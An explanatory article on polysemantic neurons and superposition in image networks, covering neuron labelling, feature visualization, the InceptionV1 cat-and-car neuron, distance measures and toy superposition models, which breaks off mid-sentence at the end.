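# Polysemantic features in neural networks: why they are hard to name and what they do to distance measures

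## Features, labels and distances in a neural network

A polysemantic feature is a quantity inside an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things in the input, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. These features are hard to name because one short description rarely fits. They also make it harder to judge how similar two inputs are by comparing the network's internal responses to them, because it is unclear what a distance over such features measures.

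### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bicycle", through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so no engineer chooses what a particular neuron will respond to.

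Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first responds to fur, the second to water, and the third to either cakes or spoked wheels. A photograph of a dog beside a birthday cake produces the activations (4, 0, 3), and a photograph of a bicycle with a sheepskin saddle cover produces (1, 0, 7). Each list is an activation vector, which marks a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the geometry is the same.

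A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, half the first neuron plus half the third is a direction, and its value is 3.5 for the dog photograph and 4 for the bicycle. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

Directions matter because a network can represent a property along a line that runs between the neurons' axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two properties lie along the axes of two neurons, one each, and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both properties, but no information is lost, because rotating back restores the original. Someone who inspects the neurons one at a time will see the properties mixed together, but can separate them by inspecting the two rotated directions instead.

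### Why researchers expected concepts in late layers

A high-level feature is a neuron or direction in a late layer, near the output, that researchers expect to track an object or concept rather than an edge or texture. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou et al., 2014) gave good evidence for this expectation. In that study, people tagged what the units (neurons) of two image networks responded to. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, while later layers had more for objects and scenes. One network had learned only to classify scenes, without any object labels, yet it developed more object units than the other.

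Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, automated the naming of units. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and examined all 512 units of its last convolutional layer, where each unit produces an activation at every position in the image. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 1 per cent. A separate vision model outlined the regions that showed each of 1,825 concepts. They scored each pair of unit and concept by dividing the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area they covered, then named each unit after its best-scoring concept. The layer's units matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit was named "airplane", although the training data had no such label. A threshold on that unit's activation identified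 airplanes in a different dataset with 85.6 per cent accuracy, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50 per cent.

The overlaps were modest. The airplane unit scored 9.0 per cent, and Bau and colleagues counted an overlap of 4 per cent or more as a match. The best match among 1,825 candidates is evidence that the unit responds to airplanes, but it does not show what else the unit responds to.

### The vocabulary of "Zoom In"

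Much of the vocabulary for that leftover problem comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article by six OpenAI researchers in the online journal *Distill*. They drew their examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier, after spending what they describe as thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of these networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that people can study and understand. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative, and they had only anecdotal evidence for the third. They compare their claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the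 last of which was badly wrong.

The glossary at the end defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", or any rule that gives one number for each input. The number need not mean anything. A *meaningful* feature genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as the presence of a floppy ear. A *pure* feature responds to a single latent variable, a property underlying the raw pixels. A *polysemantic* feature responds to several unrelated latent variables.

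The entry for "polysemantic" also defines a *multifaceted* feature as one that responds to several different cases. Polysemantic features are therefore one kind of multifaceted feature. Olah and colleagues call the other kind "real" multifaceted features, which include a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle.

The line between polysemantic neurons and neurons that detect a single feature is less firm than it looks. In InceptionV1, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later layer combines them into one dog-head detector. The same process, in which the network separates cases and then pools them, could roughly describe a neuron that responds to cats and cars. The dog-head neuron counts as detecting a single feature because left-facing and right-facing dog heads are views of one kind of thing. Whether inputs are "unrelated" is a judgement about the things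 in the pictures, and the glossary gives no test for it.

### How the word "feature" changed

The 2020 glossary defines a feature as any number computed from the input, so a feature can be polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a group that again included Olah, moved away from this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They find that defining a feature as an arbitrary function of the input misses what interests them, because cat and car seem to them to be two features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of features. They also reject "a property that humans understand", since a network might pick up on some chemical structure that no human has understood yet. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

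In this usage, "polysemantic" describes a neuron, and a feature is one of the several things the neuron responds to, so "polysemantic feature" is nearly a contradiction in terms. Many later works follow this usage. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemantic neurons as firing for many unrelated features, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the ideal neuron as responding to a single feature.

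The older sense is still in use, however. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use "feature" for small components of a model, such as neurons and directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things the word may refer to, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

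Two terms avoid the confusion. A *learned feature* is any single number read from a layer, whether or not it has one meaning. An *underlying feature* is one property of the input that the network represents. The third neuron in the invented layer is a learned feature that responds to two underlying features, cakes and spoked wheels.

The definition of polysemanticity has also changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and if changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. The 2020 glossary has no such causal condition. If a neuron fires for wheels but that response doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the neuron could be polysemantic by the 2020 definition but not by the newer one.

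### What a label has to predict

A label is a short description in ordinary language of what makes a learned feature respond. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a label as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. It has to indicate which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

Their small example shows why a label must both cover the inputs that activate a neuron and exclude those that do not. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the first three. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat. The label "animal" covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, but also the three that do not. Someone who looks only at the pictures with high activations cannot tell "animal" from the right answer, "pet". The two labels do differ in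 the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used, which is 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". The score for "dog" is 0.67.

If the neuron instead activates on the two dogs and the flamingo, "dog" again scores 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, but this time no ordinary word in between does better. Only "dog or flamingo" reaches 1, but that is two labels joined together, and a reader can't tell from it which one applies when the neuron fires.

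When activations are graded, a correlation can measure how well a label predicts them. In *NeuronScope* (2026), a simulator uses the label to predict a neuron's activation on held-out inputs, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Besides prediction, people want a label to show what will happen if something changes. One way to test this is to alter the input. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to erase only the labelled object from photographs, and the activations of neurons labelled "volcano" and "steam train" fell to near zero. This is good evidence that the object drove the activation in those photographs, but the method cannot reveal a second, unrelated trigger, because every test starts from a picture that contains the labelled object.

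Researchers can also test a neuron's label by changing its activation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish a concept that a neuron merely encodes from one that the model uses. Suppose a language model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and one of its neurons has the label "years". Researchers can replace that neuron's activation with the one it has for a different year. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. Bau and colleagues ran a cruder test on their scene network by setting units to zero. When they did this to four units, for snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

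A learned feature can activate on one subject and push the output towards another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model's text towards war. Together, the feature's inputs and its effect on the output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

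Even thorough testing can miss some of the stimuli that activate a neuron. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, including tests with artificial images of curves at many angles and a set of handwritten weights that reproduced much of the neurons' behaviour. They still allowed that some other, rare stimulus might activate these neurons.

### Four distances

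A distance expresses the difference between two vectors as one number. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) use one to measure how far an altered input is from the original. They point out that the choice of distance influences which altered input a search finds. Four distances are relevant here.

The simplest distance, L0, counts the coordinates that differ. From (4, 0, 3) to (1, 0, 7), the first and third coordinates change, so the L0 distance is 2. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the straight-line distance between the points, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Here the angle is 45 degrees, which gives 0.29.

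All four numbers depend on the third neuron, whose value is 3 for the cake and 7 for the wheels. If cakes and wheels each had their own neuron, the vectors would be (4, 0, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 7). The photographs and their underlying features would be the same.

| Distance | Cakes and wheels share a neuron | Cakes and wheels have separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Changed coordinates (L0) | 2 | 3 |
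| L1 | 7 | 13 |
| Euclidean (L2) | 5 | 8.2 |
| Cosine | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The shared neuron distorts the cosine distance most. Both photographs have a sizeable activation on it, for unrelated reasons, and this lowers the cosine distance between them.

Polysemantic neurons do not always distort distances. In the example from Shi and colleagues, two properties lie along directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the Euclidean and cosine distances stay the same, but the L1 distance and the number of changed coordinates can still change. Whether polysemantic neurons distort a distance therefore depends on how the underlying features share the space and on which distance one uses.

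Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so a natural alternative is to measure distance in a network's late layers. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, doubts this solution because, if some high-level features are polysemantic and hard to interpret, a distance over them may be no better justified than one over pixels.

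## The neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use an InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55 (unit 55 of the layer mixed4e), as their example of a polysemantic feature. They report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had already described the neuron in *Feature Visualization* as responding to two types of animal faces, cats and foxes, and to car bodies. The 2020 list omits foxes and adds cat legs. Neither article reports how often each kind of input activates the neuron, so even the list of inputs it responds to is uncertain.

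### How feature visualization works

Feature visualization produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise and feed it to the network. For every pixel, they compute how much the neuron's activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. They then adjust all the pixels a little to raise the activation, and repeat. Most pictures in their article took 2,560 steps.

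Without further constraints, optimizing an image to activate the neuron produces fine noise that resembles nothing. The researchers link this noise to adversarial examples, slightly changed inputs that a model misclassifies. To suppress it, they randomly shift, rescale and rotate the image by small amounts at each step, so that a pattern grows only if it still activates the neuron after these changes. They also adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which keeps fine patterns from dominating. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but they also raise the risk that a picture includes things that merely tend to accompany what the neuron detects.

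One optimisation run produces one picture, which may show only one of a neuron's triggers. The researchers therefore optimise several pictures together, with a penalty for similarity. For each picture, they build a table with one entry for every pair of neurons in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all positions in the image. They compute the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of pictures and subtract these similarities from the quantity they maximise. A picture that resembles the others therefore lowers the total unless it activates the neuron more strongly.

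This diversity term can correct a wrong first impression. For a neuron in layer mixed4a, simple optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron more likely detected fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

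For neuron 4e:55, optimizing with a diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. A car in one of these images therefore doesn't prove that the neuron responds to cars.

### What photographs add

Top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset for which a neuron has its highest activations, help with this problem because optimisation played no part in making them. They also show which triggers occur in practice. But a photograph contains many things at once, so a neuron that fires for a photograph of a car might be responding to the road. In an optimised picture, the procedure added each detail while raising the activation. Each kind of evidence therefore partly makes up for the other's weakness.

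A short list of top examples can also leave out a whole category. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe a neuron whose top nine images all show human faces, although it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another neuron responds to flowers, but none of its top nine images contain any. If cats activated 4e:55 somewhat more strongly than cars, its top nine photographs could all be cats. Also looking at photographs that produce moderate activations reduces this risk.

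### Whether cats and cars share a visual property

Perhaps 4e:55 has a single meaning that nobody has named. A car seen from the front has a headlight on each side of its grille, much as a cat has an eye on each side of its nose. A neuron that detected two bright spots with a textured area between them would respond to both, and it would count as monosemantic.

Olah and colleagues reject this reading, saying that feature visualization shows the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". This is reasonable evidence, because if two bright spots were enough, the optimisation would be unlikely to add whiskers or shiny bodywork. The cat legs also count against a face-like pattern, since a leg has nothing like a pair of eyes.

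But the evidence is not conclusive. The diversity term rewards pictures for looking different, so it could produce several variations of one shared pattern. The shared pattern could also cause most of the neuron's activation, while the whiskers and the shine each add a little. A direct test would be to cover the headlights in photographs of cars, or to show the network artificial images that contain only the two spots and the textured middle. Olah and colleagues used artificial images to test their curve detectors, but they report no such test for 4e:55.

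### How far the pictures can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, question whether feature visualizations explain how networks process ordinary images. They first built networks whose feature visualizations are misleading. In one case, they took two units from the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from optimised pictures, with 99.49 per cent accuracy, and used it to switch between the two units. The resulting unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when the input is an optimised picture. Its feature visualization therefore shows a donut, although it responds to feathers in photographs.

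The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a different network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

Nobody tampered with 4e:55, so these demonstrations show only that a neuron's picture can misrepresent its behaviour. A second experiment is more relevant because it used an unmodified InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues made feature visualizations for the last layer's units, each of which stands for a known class, and fed the pictures back into the network. They then compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers,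 and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualization of "cat" produced activations about as unlike those from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would.

This is a real problem for the claim that the pictures show how the network handles photographs. It applies less directly to 4e:55, because the experiment tested pictures made for output units, not for neurons inside the network.

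Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from extremes. Suppose a person knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Whatever rule the person uses to predict the activation for other inputs, some unit with the same extremes will make the rule wrong by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, but it covers only the worst case and does not show that units in trained networks usually behave this way. The same reasoning applies to the single photograph with the highest activation, since it is one of the extremes.

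They advise using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and combining it with photographs. They add that others have found ways to manipulate the photographs too.

Anyone can check whether 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars by feeding the network photographs of each. The claim that the cats and cars have no subtle property in common is much more vulnerable to this criticism, because it depends on the optimised pictures.

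### Many appearances, one meaning

Before 2017, researchers had seen neurons that respond to puzzling mixtures of inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon "mixed selectivity". The earliest mention it found in the machine learning literature is in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016).

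Nguyen and colleagues wanted a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a neuron. They grouped images that activate it into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. For the output neuron trained to detect grocery stores, this produced pictures of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. These pictures look very different, but they all belong to one concept, which was already named in the training data.

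A neuron deeper inside the network was harder to explain. The picture optimised to activate it looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested the label "something underwater". When they looked beyond those 15, they also found bells, human faces and trucks. The optimisation converged on something like a turtle with goggles even when they started it from an average of faces or cars.

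Nguyen and colleagues then used two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an activation. One gave noisy results, and the other highlighted the outlines of quite different objects, many with a circular shape that vaguely resembled goggles. They could not tell whether the neuron mixed several concepts, detected a curved outline, or formed part of a code spread over many neurons. A shared shape is more plausible here than for 4e:55 because every starting point led to the same picture, but the comparison is only suggestive because their method had no diversity term.

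Two neurons in InceptionV1 show that a neuron can respond to varied inputs and still have one meaning. One detects dog heads. Its feature visualization has an impossible geometry, but Olah and colleagues found that photographs supported the label. They suggest testing it further with a 3D model of a dog's head turned to different angles. The other, in layer mixed5a, responds to balls. In *Feature Visualization*, the diversity term produced images of several types of ball for this neuron, but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

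All these neurons are multifaceted, but the dog-head and ball neurons, unlike 4e:55, have labels that extend to new cases. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to footballs, golf balls and tennis balls can reasonably expect it to respond to a volleyball, whereas the responses of 4e:55 to cat faces and car fronts give no good reason to expect anything in particular about rabbits or lorries.

### Whether "unrelated" is a fact about the network

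The volleyball example relies on a category, "ball", that people already have. *Semantics and explanation* argues more generally that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept of whiskers. A neuron could respond to a regular property that no language has a word for, and people would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

Whether a neuron is called monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on finding a word for what its triggers share. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) call one neuron monosemantic because the many kinds of object that activate it are all elliptical. They call another polysemantic because it activates for apples, sports and net-like patterns. Without the word "elliptical", the first neuron's triggers might have looked like a random collection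 too.

Some researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a measurement. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, take the 100 images that most activate a neuron, crop each to the part that matters for the activation, and pass them to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They divide CLIP's activation vectors for these images into two clusters. If images in different clusters are much further apart than images in the same cluster, they count the neuron as more polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also uses CLIP to measure how distinct a neuron's groups of images are. It proposes its index as a quick way to find candidates for closer study.

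These scores make the judgement consistent, but the distances come from CLIP rather than the network under study. If CLIP puts cats and cars far apart, that reflects what CLIP learned from images and their descriptions. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume networks like CLIP are a good guide to what people find interpretable, and they recommend tests with human feedback.

The weights into a neuron offer evidence from inside the network. For each of a neuron's top images, Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation. They multiply the earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which the later activation changes with it:

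contribution of neuron i = activation of i × (change in the later activation ÷ change in the activation of i)

For each image, the method lists how much earlier neurons contributed to the activation of the neuron being studied, then groups the images by these lists. One neuron's images separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars. In each case, different earlier neurons had driven the activation for the two groups. The groups were better separated than those produced by clustering the images by the activations in the neuron's own layer. Those activations also reflect everything else in the photograph, so for a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, two photographs could look far apart just because one contained an airplane and the other a boat.

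Applying this method to 4e:55 would give evidence about whether cats and cars share a property that activates the neuron. If the same earlier neurons drove the activation for both, cats and cars would probably have something visual in common. If whisker and fur detectors drove it for cats and shiny metal detectors drove it for cars, the network would be computing the two separately. However, Dreyer and colleagues worked on other networks, and neither article on 4e:55 reports this analysis.

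Even clearly separate pathways would not show that cats and cars are unrelated. The dog-head neuron also has separate pathways, for left-facing and right-facing heads, and those are related. The weights out of 4e:55 can help because they show how later layers use its activation. If later neurons respond in the same way whether 4e:55 fires for a cat or a car, the network treats the two as one thing, even if people see them as unrelated. If later neurons combine 4e:55 with other neurons to tell cats from cars, the network treats them as two things that share a neuron, perhaps to save space.

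So examining the network can show whether it computes the cases separately and whether it later treats them differently. But people have to judge whether cats and cars belong under one idea.

### Trying out labels for 4e:55

The table compares five possible labels with the triggers that the two articles report.

| Possible label | Reported triggers it misses | Untested responses it predicts |
|---|---|---|
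| Cat face | Car fronts, cat legs, foxes | None |
| Cat | Car fronts, foxes | Cats' tails and backs |
| Cat face, car front or cat leg | Foxes | None |
| Front of an animal or vehicle | Cat legs | Human faces, horses, buses |
| Thing that can move | None | Birds, fish, people, ships |

The labels with a single ordinary meaning are wrong whenever the input is a car. The more abstract labels cover more of the reported triggers, but they also imply that the neuron responds to a huge range of other things, which is probably false. For instance, InceptionV1's training images include around a hundred kinds of dog, and dogs appear in neither list for this neuron.

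The list joined by "or" seems the best choice, and it may be quite accurate as a prediction of when the neuron fires. But as with "dog or flamingo", a reader can't tell from the label which item made the neuron fire. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show a cat's face, 30 a car front and 20 a cat's leg, with no overlap, and that the neuron fires for exactly these 100. The label "cat face" has an overlap score of 0.5, while the list scores a perfect 1. But when the neuron fires, a reader of the list knows only that the chances are 50 per cent for a cat's face, 30 per cent for a car front and 20 per cent for a cat's leg. These chances would be quite different in a set of street photographs.

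The same uncertainty is harmless for the dog-head neuron, because a reader may not know which way the head is facing but still knows that the picture shows a dog's head. For 4e:55, two photographs with the same activation might have nothing in common that a person would recognise, as with the cakes and wheels in the invented layer.

It is also unclear when such a list is complete. The foxes may be a fourth item, and further searching might turn up a fifth. Because the items follow no rule, the known ones don't help predict the others.

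### Twenty-five meanings for one connection

The difficulty grows when researchers try to follow how one neuron affects another. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the link amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Each connection from 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer has only one weight, which applies to cats and cars alike. Suppose the weight is 0.6 and the later neuron helps to detect cars, among other things. A car front that gives 4e:55 an activation of 5 adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the later neuron's input. A cat's face that gives the same activation also adds 3. The weight is useful for cars but misleading for cats, so another connection has to cancel the cat's effect, perhaps one with a negative weight from a neuron that detects whiskers. Someone who looks only at the weight of 0.6 cannot tell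 which effect training favoured and which is a side effect. Changing the weight to correct one effect also changes the other.

A connection between two monosemantic neurons links one pair of meanings. If each neuron has five meanings, the connection links 25 pairs, and a path through three such neurons has 125 combinations. Some of these may not matter, because some meanings may never occur in the same image and other weights may cancel some of the effects. A researcher has to look beyond the connection to find out which ones matter.

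Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their effort to explain networks through circuits, although they think researchers can still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its connections to some extent. They hoped researchers might train networks without these neurons, or "unfold" a trained network so that each meaning has its own neuron. Dreyer and colleagues' method is a step towards unfolding because it assigns each new image to one of several "virtual" neurons according to which earlier neurons drove the activation. If researchers could split each of the two neurons in the example into five, they would still have 25 pairs, but they could examine the pairs one at a time.

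## The car detector stored in dog neurons

InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains neuron 4e:55, also has a neuron in a middle layer, mixed4c, that seems to detect only cars. Olah and colleagues examined the weights leading into it and found that it responds to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. They were surprised to find that the network spreads this signal over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect other things, in particular dogs, rather than passing it to another neuron that detects only cars.

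Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Under a later, stricter definition, a layer is in superposition if it stores more underlying features than it has neurons, along directions that are not all at right angles.

Olah and colleagues argue from this circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had a clean car signal in mixed4c and mixed it with dogs one layer later, so the mixing didn't happen because the network couldn't tell them apart. Training has no intentions, but it tends to keep weights that reduce the network's errors, so they conclude that the mixing probably helps. They think it frees neurons for more important tasks.

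### How a later layer can recover the car

Car and dog features can share neurons as long as a later layer can distinguish them. Suppose that four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and that a car adds 2 to all four. A car alone then produces the activations (2, 2, 2, 2), and a beagle alone produces (4, 0, 0, 0). A later neuron can detect the car by adding the four activations, halving the total, subtracting 2, and replacing any negative result with zero. Its output is 8/2 − 2 = 2 for the car and 4/2 − 2 = 0 for the beagle.

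The method fails when too many objects appear together. A beagle beside a poodle produces (4, 4, 0, 0), which has the same total as a car. With a beagle in front of a car, the beagle neuron's value is 6 instead of 4. Olah and colleagues therefore say that the network can accurately retrieve the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not occur together.

Spreading the car signal across more dog neurons reduces the confusion. If 100 dog neurons share it, the car adds only 0.4 to each, and a lone beagle produces a car reading of 0.4, compared with 4 for a real car. The car's direction is then almost at right angles to every dog neuron's axis. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

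The circuit is good evidence that InceptionV1 could separate cars from dogs, but weaker evidence that mixing them in the same neurons helps the network. Olah and colleagues describe a single case and do not report whether the network would do worse with a dedicated car neuron in the next layer.

### A network small enough to check

To find out when training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built networks for which they had chosen all the underlying features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each underlying feature. Each number is zero with probability S, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter list of m numbers and then rebuild the original:

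h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights. Each column is the direction along which the network stores one underlying feature. Multiplying the activation vector h by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its direction. The bias b adds a fixed number to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

The product WᵀW is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between the feature directions. Its diagonal entries determine how much of each feature is recovered in its own reading, and its off-diagonal entries determine the interference, which is the false signal that one feature produces in another's reading.

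Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a weighted total of the squared errors:

loss = sum over all inputs and features of I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. For example, floppy ears might have high importance for a network that has to distinguish dog breeds.

Superposition never helps a network without the ReLU. The network keeps the m most important features, gives each a direction at right angles to the rest, and drops the others. With the ReLU, whether superposition helps depends on how often the features occur.

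Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, which has two features and one neuron. Each feature is fully present with probability p and otherwise absent. If the network stores only the first feature and always reports the second as absent, the expected squared error is p. It could instead store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that a positive activation means the first feature and a negative one means the second. Errors then occur only when both features are present and cancel out, which makes both readings wrong and gives an expected squared error of 2p². Sharing the neuron reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02 when each feature is present a tenth of the time, but increases it when each is present more than half the time.

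This requires the threshold. Shi and colleagues show that without one, even the best readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to store five features of different importance in two neurons. When the features were almost always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in directions that form a pentagon.

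Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The features in the experiment were only numbers, but naming them makes the example easier to follow. If each direction has length 1, the two neurons respond as follows.

| Underlying feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| Dog | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| Bread | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
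| Boat | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

The first neuron's activation rises for cars and, more weakly, for clocks and boats, and falls for dogs and bread. The second neuron's activation rises for clocks and dogs, falls for bread and boats, and does not change for cars. Both neurons are polysemantic, although the person who chose the five features sees them as quite distinct.

The inner product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.309, and for non-neighbouring directions it is cos 144° = −0.809. A car of strength 1 therefore produces a reading of 1 for the car, 0.309 for the clock and the boat, and −0.809 for the dog and the bread. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.309 also removes the two small positive readings, but it reduces the car's reading to 0.691.

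The pentagon is better than storing two features and dropping three only if the network has a threshold. Suppose all five features are equally important and exactly one is present, at strength 1. Over the five possible inputs, a network that stores two features perfectly and drops the other three has a total squared error of 3. The pentagon without a ReLU or a bias has a total of 7.5, and shortening its five directions lowers this to 3 at best, which is no improvement. With the ReLU, the original pentagon has a total of 0.95, even without a bias.

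The network can improve further by lengthening the directions to make up for the bias. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, it recovers any single feature of strength 1 exactly, but loses any feature weaker than 0.309. Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons have both a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

### When the threshold fails

If two features are present, their activation vectors add. The next table gives the network's output for several inputs, with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309.

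| Present, at strength 1 | Car | Clock | Dog | Bread | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly detects a car and a clock together, but when a car and a dog appear together, it misses both and detects a clock. The car and dog directions add up to 0.618 times the clock direction, so the activation vector is identical to the one a clock of strength 0.618 produces. No threshold or other method of reading the vector could tell the two cases apart.

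Such failures are uncommon when the features are rare. If each of the five features appears independently in a tenth of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8 per cent of inputs. If each appears in half of inputs, this rises to 81 per cent.

Which features occur together also matters. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appeared together and on features that never did. The networks tended to store the first kind at right angles, or side by side if there was no room, and the second kind in opposite directions. This fits the table, where neighbouring features can still be detected when both are present, but the car and the dog cannot. It also fits Olah and colleagues' explanation of the car circuit, since cars and dogs are good candidates for sharing neurons if few photographs show both.

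Larger layers can tolerate more active features at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when the same formula identifies exactly the right features, if each feature is simply on or off. When d neurons store n features along well-spread directions and the active features are a random selection, the method almost always works for up to roughly d/log n active features. If it has to work for every possible selection, the limit is roughly √d. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, these expressions come to about 720 and 100. The results describe how the limits grow, so the real numbers could differ by a constant factor.

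### Which features get a neuron of their own

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues treat the room in a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

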